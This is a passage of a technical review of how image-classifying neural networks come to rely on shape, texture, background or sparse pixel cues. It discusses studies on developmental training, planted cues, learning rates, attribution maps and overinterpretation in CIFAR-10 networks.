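If fine texture competes with shape, removing it during training might make a network rely more on shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea based on how human eyesight matures. Newborns have blurred vision, weak colour perception and low sensitivity to contrast, all of which improve with age. Lu and colleagues degraded a network's training images in the same ways, then gradually reduced the effects over the equivalent of 25 years.

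Ordinary training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, gave ResNet-50s a shape bias of 34%. Three versions of the developmental training gave 70%, 83% and 90%. On normal photographs, the version with a 70% shape bias was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.03% against 62.99%, while the 83% version was about 4 points less accurate.

The increase also appeared on pictures of scenes arranged to form a hidden shape, such as buildings that together form an animal. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.71% of the time, while the most shape-biased developmental network, this time trained on ImageNet, named it 36.21% of the time. A network trained on stylized images reached only 14.32%, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict images.

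Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the degradations. Blur, the degradation most like low resolution, contributed little to these gains.

| Degradations early in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and weak colour | 44% |
| Low contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Their strongest blur imitates eyesight that can resolve about 15 cycles across the image, close to CIFAR-10's limit of 16. It removes more detail than shrinking the image to 32 by 32 pixels, because it also weakens coarser patterns. By their formula, a pattern of 10 cycles keeps only about 4% of its contrast. Yet blur alone raised shape bias by only 7 points, similar to the 6 points Hermann and colleagues gained by blurring half of a network's training images.

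Lu and colleagues imitated low contrast sensitivity by deleting the weakest waves in each image, whatever their frequency. The remaining waves mostly carried the object's large-scale structure. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels instead removes high-frequency waves and keeps low-frequency ones, even if they are weak. Faint, broad variations in a lawn or a coat would therefore survive in CIFAR-10 but not in the early developmental images.

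Developmental training also differs from CIFAR-10 training in its timing, because the network is trained on degraded images first and sharp ones later. Lu and colleagues test it on sharp images, so a high shape bias means that it classified by shape even though the texture was plainly visible. A CIFAR-10 network is never trained on fine texture, so it may not use fur simply because the images don't show it. It might rely on fur more than shape if it were trained on images that showed both.

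When Lu and colleagues used the same degradations in random order, the network made fewer choices by shape. *Temporally Resolution Decrement* (2021) argues that switching repeatedly between two resolutions raises shape bias, and that a steady increase does not help in the same way because successive stages are too similar. The two methods differ in more than their schedule, but both give the network coarse and detailed images to compare, which CIFAR-10 training does not.

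Finally, blurring a photograph doesn't change its number of pixels. A 3 by 3 filter covers about 1% of the width of a blurred 224 by 224 photograph, compared with 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The early layers of a CIFAR-10 network can therefore respond to whole parts, such as an ear, while the early layers of a network for blurred photographs cover only a small piece of a smooth gradient.

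### Cue conflict in very small images

None of the cue-conflict experiments discussed so far used images as small as CIFAR-10's. The smallest were the 64 by 64 images in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, which can show 32 cycles, twice as many as CIFAR-10 images can. A cue-conflict score for CIFAR-10 networks would be useful, but shrinking the existing test images would not give a fair one.

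Shrinking the image of a cat with an elephant's skin to 32 by 32 pixels removes the wrinkles and leaves a grey cat. The image would then test shape against colour, because it would contain almost no texture, and the answer "cat" would not show that a network prefers shape to texture. Textures made from many copies of an object, such as bottles, might survive better, but Kim and colleagues show that cues of this kind can contain recognisable contours, in which case the small images would test one shape against another.

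Such a test would also need an untrained network for comparison. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) measured whether a network's responses to a cue-conflict image were closer to its responses to an image with the same shape or to one with the same texture. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights showed a fairly strong shape bias, which it can't have learned from photographs.

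It is easier to test outline against colour in small images. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) used negatives, which swap light and dark areas. This changes an object's colour but not its shape, so a network that relied on the outline alone should still recognise it. They conclude that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias in this sense. Jo and Bengio describe earlier work by Hosseini and Poovendran in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 did poorly on negatives. Those networks reached at most about 84% on ordinary images, and people also find negatives harder to recognise, but the result suggests that the outline alone was not enough for these networks to recognise objects reliably.

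## Why networks trained on the same small images use different cues

The cues a network learns to use depend partly on how well each one predicts the label and partly on training settings unrelated to the photographs, such as how far the weights move at each step.

### A planted cue with no exceptions

Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, gave networks a cue that always matched the image's class but was unrelated to shape. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and altered them in one of three ways. The simplest was to change a single pixel, using a different position and colour for each class. For the other two, they converted the photographs to greyscale and added either faint noise or scattered black and white pixels, in a fixed pattern for each class.

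Malhotra and Bowers then trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101 networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet. Even with a pattern of one pixel out of 50,176, accuracy was nearly perfect when the test images carried the right pattern for their class. It fell to zero when they swapped the patterns, so that a dog might carry the cat pixel, and to chance when they removed the patterns.

In another experiment, a VGG-16 first trained on the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and then on photographs with the planted pixel. It still came to depend on the pixel, and its accuracy on images without the pixel ended up close to chance. In a third experiment, only three of the ten classes had a planted pixel. The network classified the seven unaltered classes with nearly 90% accuracy but depended completely on the pixel for the other three.

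Malhotra and Bowers conclude that these networks have no built-in preference for shape. Their results support this, but a natural cue would rarely be so reliable and conspicuous. The pixel identified the class every time, so relying on it was the best strategy the training images offered. Enlarging a 32 by 32 photograph adds no real detail, so the planted pixel or noise was also the only sharp, fine pattern in an otherwise smooth image.

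Several optimisation and regularisation methods produced the same pattern of results, so the choice of training method seems to matter little when a cue has no exceptions. Natural backgrounds do have exceptions, such as airplanes on tarmac.

### Learning rates and exceptions

A network learns in small steps. Each step measures the error on a batch of training images and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it:

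$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to the weights), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how the learning rate affects a network's reliance on planted cues that match the class in a known share of the training images. In one of their datasets, MNIST-CIFAR, each image combines a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. Each class has its own digit, which appears in 90% of that class's training images. In the test images, the digits are unrelated to the classes, so a network that used only the digit would get 10% right.

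Accuracy on these test images rose with the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of a ResNet-18 as they changed each one.

| Setting varied | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 24.3% | 47.5% |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 24.2% | 47.1% |
| Momentum | 25.9% | 46.4% |
| Batch size | 26.0% | 46.2% |
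| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 24.7% | 46.1% |
| Focal loss | 25.9% | 40.4% |
| ASAM | 26.3% | 34.1% |

Momentum carries part of each weight update into the next. Focal loss makes images that the network classifies poorly count more, and ASAM favours weights that can change slightly without raising the error much.

The architecture and the kind of training data are the same in every row, so cue use must depend on how the network is trained as well as on the data. The rows are not fully independent, because momentum also increases the effective step size. Some of the improvement may come from better learning in general, since higher learning rates also raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

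The size of the effect depended on the architecture. In a fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters, accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR stayed between 35.2% and 35.4% at all learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues trained this network with 25% exceptions, compared with 10% for ResNet-18, so the comparison between the two networks is not exact.

One explanation starts from earlier findings that networks learn simple cues first, whatever the learning rate. At first, a network uses the digit to classify most images correctly and misclassifies the rest. A high learning rate makes the weights and class scores grow quickly, so the network assigns very high confidence to these wrong answers.

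Confident errors have a large effect on training. Suppose there are two classes, and the score of the class that the cue suggests exceeds the other by a margin $m$. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, the error on one image is

$$\ell_{\text{typical}} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \ell_{\text{exception}} = \log(1+e^{m})$$

In a batch of 90 typical images and 10 exceptions, the exceptions account for 32% of the total error when the margin is 1 and 99% when it is 5, because the error on each typical image has almost vanished by then. Their share of the error's slope with respect to the margin rises from 23% to 94%, so the next training steps mostly correct the mistakes that the digit caused. At a low learning rate this pressure is weaker, and the network can keep using the digit while memorising the exceptions one by one.

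Across several planted-cue datasets, networks did better on the test images when exceptions had made up a larger share of the batch error at some point in training. This fits the explanation, but the learning rate changes both quantities, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. Barsbey and colleagues also prove that the correction mainly affects the part of a network that uses the misleading cue. The proof assumes that the part using the object has already learned a stable rule, so it does not explain how the network learns to recognise the object.

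The mechanism also fits the results of Malhotra and Bowers. Their planted pixels matched the class in every training image, so relying on them caused no confident errors that would have led the networks to use the objects instead.

### Blue sky during training

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) observed a conflict of this kind in unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the whole training set at every step and tracked the error on each image. They then selected the images whose error had just risen or fallen the most and grouped them by eye.

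Many of these images fell into pairs of opposing groups. One pair was airplanes against the sky and other objects against the sky. Any change that makes the network treat sky as a stronger sign of an airplane reduces the error on the first group and increases it on the second. Wheels and headlights produced a similar conflict between automobiles and trucks, so opposing signals can come from the object as well as the background.

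Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that sky has a strong influence early in training because it is easy to detect. An untrained network has no features for telling a bird from an airplane, but it responds to a large area of blue, so the fastest way to reduce the error is to learn how likely each class is when there is sky.

As training continues, the balance between the two groups becomes unstable. Let $u$ be the distance between the network's current use of sky and the best compromise for the two groups. Close to that compromise, the error is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply it curves. One training step then gives

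$$u_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,u_t$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is greater than 2, the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. This happens when $h$ exceeds 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or 2,000 at a rate of 0.001. The curvature tends to increase during training because the network becomes more sensitive to the features it uses.

The network then alternates between overestimating and underestimating the probability of "airplane" for images with sky. The swings grow until the error on the whole training set jumps. According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, this jump either makes the network rely less on sky or moves it to a very different set of weights. Barsbey and colleagues note that the effect does not appear when training is modelled with infinitely small steps, which is one reason to suspect that the learning rate matters.

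Rosenfeld and Risteski tested the prediction by giving the ResNet-18 a plain block of sky colour at different points in training. The network's class probabilities first settled and then swung back and forth, as they had predicted. Colour alone can therefore shift this network's output, although a plain block is unlike any photograph of an object.

They found the same pattern in other architectures, including a small vision transformer. But they looked for the most extreme images and showed only 20 per group. Their results describe how a background cue can affect training, and do not measure how much of a finished network's accuracy depends on it.

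### Attribution maps for CIFAR-10

Barsbey and colleagues also compared learning rates on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where nobody had planted a cue. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares a photograph $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often plain black. The method gradually blends the baseline into the photograph and adds up how strongly the class score responds to each pixel along the way. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

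$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the class score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. Suppose the airplane score is 6 points higher for the photograph than for the baseline, and every pixel contributes positively. If the sky pixels contribute 2 of those points, the background's share is one third.

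They calculated this share automatically with DeepLabV3, a network that labels each pixel as object or background. They also measured how widely the attributions spread over the image, assuming that backgrounds and surfaces produce a more scattered map than contours.

Networks trained at higher learning rates gave the background a smaller share of the attribution, and their attributions were less scattered. In the example maps, networks trained at low rates gave much more weight to the background and to the object's colour or texture, while the attributions of those trained at high rates tended to follow the object's contours. A second attribution method, DeepLift, produced similar maps.

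The graphs scale the background share to its own minimum and maximum, so they show that it fell but not by how much. The example maps also come from a very selective sample of images. Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at a low rate and ten at a high rate, then chose test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly. The maps therefore compare the evidence behind mostly right answers with that behind mostly wrong ones. The difference could be much smaller on images that both kinds of network classify correctly.

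Barsbey and colleagues plot CIFAR-10 accuracies of about 60% to 75%, far below the 95% of a well-trained ResNet-18. In these experiments they kept the learning rate constant and used no weight penalty. Standard CIFAR-10 training often starts at a rate of 0.1 and reduces it later. Networks trained the standard way therefore resemble the high-rate group more closely, and they may not use backgrounds as heavily as the low-rate networks did.

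A high learning rate may be needed only briefly. When Barsbey and colleagues started training at 0.1 and then reduced the rate to 0.001, about 1,000 steps at the higher rate were enough to gain almost all the accuracy of a constant high rate. At 100 images per step, that is two passes through the training set. They measured only accuracy in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the use of backgrounds also changes that early.

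Separating object from background in a 32 by 32 photograph is difficult, and small errors matter. Suppose a cat fills a rectangle of 20 by 10 pixels. A mask that is one pixel too wide on every side includes 64 background pixels, almost a third of the cat's true area. These pixels lie along the outline, where contour-based networks have much of their attribution. A slight change in the mask could therefore shift a good deal of attribution between object and background.

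Even with a perfect mask, the formula gives black fur no attribution when the baseline is black, however much the network depends on that fur, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel.

A more direct test would change the cue and compare how the two kinds of network respond. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general method for finding such changes. It compares how networks from two training procedures use their training images, and looks for image alterations that affect the predictions of one kind of network but not the other. Its case studies compare training with and without data augmentation, with and without pretraining, and with different settings for gradient descent. For Barsbey and colleagues' networks, one such alteration would be to turn the sky green. If this changed the predictions of low-rate networks much more often than those of high-rate networks,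 it would be stronger evidence than the maps.

### Classifying images from 51 pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did intervene on CIFAR-10 images, by masking nearly all of the pixels. They wanted to find the smallest set of pixels that would still let a network classify an image confidently. For a set of pixels $S$, the requirement is

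$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every other pixel set to the average value, $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99.

Carter and colleagues tested every remaining pixel at each step and masked the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence the least. The pixels that remain longest are the most useful for keeping the prediction. Among images that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 of the 1,024, were enough on average to keep the prediction.

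They then kept only the last 5% of pixels in every image, about 51, and measured accuracy again. They trained new networks on these 51-pixel images to find out whether the information in the pixels generalised from training images to test images. For comparison, they trained other networks on 51 pixels chosen at random.

| Network | Whole images | Same network, its own chosen pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
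|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG-16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of each image was removed, and on average they were slightly more confident than on the full images. Four people classified 100 of the 51-pixel images with 19.2% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and to 68.2% with half of them.

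Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat chance by using links between colour and class, such as blue sky behind airplanes, ships and birds. The comparison favours the new networks, because they trained on 50,000 sparse images and the people had no practice with such images. The original networks had not trained on sparse images either, but the procedure selected pixels to suit them.

Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains sparse patterns that mean nothing to people but predict the label, and that networks use these patterns as strong evidence. They call this overinterpretation. If they are right, a network might not need a visible outline or texture, since 51 scattered pixels can show very little of either.

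### How the choice of pixels can reveal the label

The weakness in the retraining test is that a trained network chose the pixels after seeing the whole image. Its choice can reveal its answer, even if the chosen pixels contain little evidence of the class on their own. In an extreme case, a procedure could keep pixels from the top left corner of every airplane image and the bottom right corner of every frog image, and a new network could learn the classes from the positions alone. There are about $2^{288}$ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, so the positions can encode far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

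As a precaution, Carter and colleagues preserve confidence in the class that the network predicts, even when that class is wrong. Their procedure therefore cannot add the true label to an image that the network gets wrong. But it can still pass on the network's prediction, which is right more than 92% of the time.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pixels selected using a different architecture, and their results suggest that this happens. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

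| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet-20 | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.17% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG-16 | 93.69% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels, and hardly at all on which network learns from them. A ResNet-20 reaches 92.52% on whole images but 94.88% on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet-18 chose. This is probably because the selection passes on some of the information that the ResNet-18 extracted from the whole image.

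Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence of real signals that any architecture can use. Both explanations may be partly true. Training a classifier on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white and every other pixel black, would measure how much the choice of positions reveals about the network's prediction. But the colours of the chosen pixels could also reveal the prediction, for example if the procedure kept only the bluest pixels whenever the network predicted "airplane".

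The random pixels avoid this problem because their selection does not depend on the image's content. New networks given only these pixels still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the chance rate. On average, one pixel is visible in each area of about 4.5 by 4.5 pixels, which is too sparse to show fur or the edge of an ear. The pixels mostly show the rough arrangement of colours across the object and its background. The accuracy they allow is perhaps the study's most useful measure of the available information, but it doesn't show how much of that information comes from the object and how much from the background.

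The locations of the chosen pixels don't settle that question either. For ResNet-20, they clustered along the bottom border of the image, as if the network were using the ground as a cue. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from their rule for choosing between pixels when masking any one of them would have the same effect. When they added tiny random amounts to the network's outputs to break these ties at random and repeated the procedure on 1,000 images, the chosen pixels moved towards the centre.

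A faster version of the procedure, which uses gradients to decide what to mask, selected many pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues used this version for ImageNet, where the pixels also clustered near the borders, and inferred that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. That inference is weakened because the choice of algorithm can move the selected pixels towards the edges. Both sets of pixels may be enough for a confident prediction even if the network does not depend on them when given the whole image.

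### Pixels that work for only one network

The pixels that one network needed to classify an image were usually not enough for another. Carter and colleagues took the 51-pixel test images that one ResNet-18 classified with 94.8% accuracy and showed them to other networks trained on whole images. A second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights and other chance variations in training, classified 25.8% of them correctly. A VGG-16 classified 27.5% correctly, and a ResNet-20 29.2%.

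This suggests that networks with the same architecture, training photographs and training recipe can come to respond to different patterns by chance alone. It does not establish that they use different cues in ordinary photographs. The procedure searches for whatever keeps one network confident on a mostly blank image, so it may find quirks that have little effect when the rest of the image is present. An image with 95% of its pixels masked is also very unlike the training photographs, even though the remaining pixels keep their original colours.

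Ensembles that averaged the outputs of five networks needed more pixels than single networks to reach the same confidence, presumably because several networks had to respond to the same pattern. Networks also needed more pixels when Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out 20% of the pixels in both training and test images. These networks lost 1 to 3 points of accuracy on ordinary test images but gained 5 to 6 points on images with added noise, blur and other distortions.
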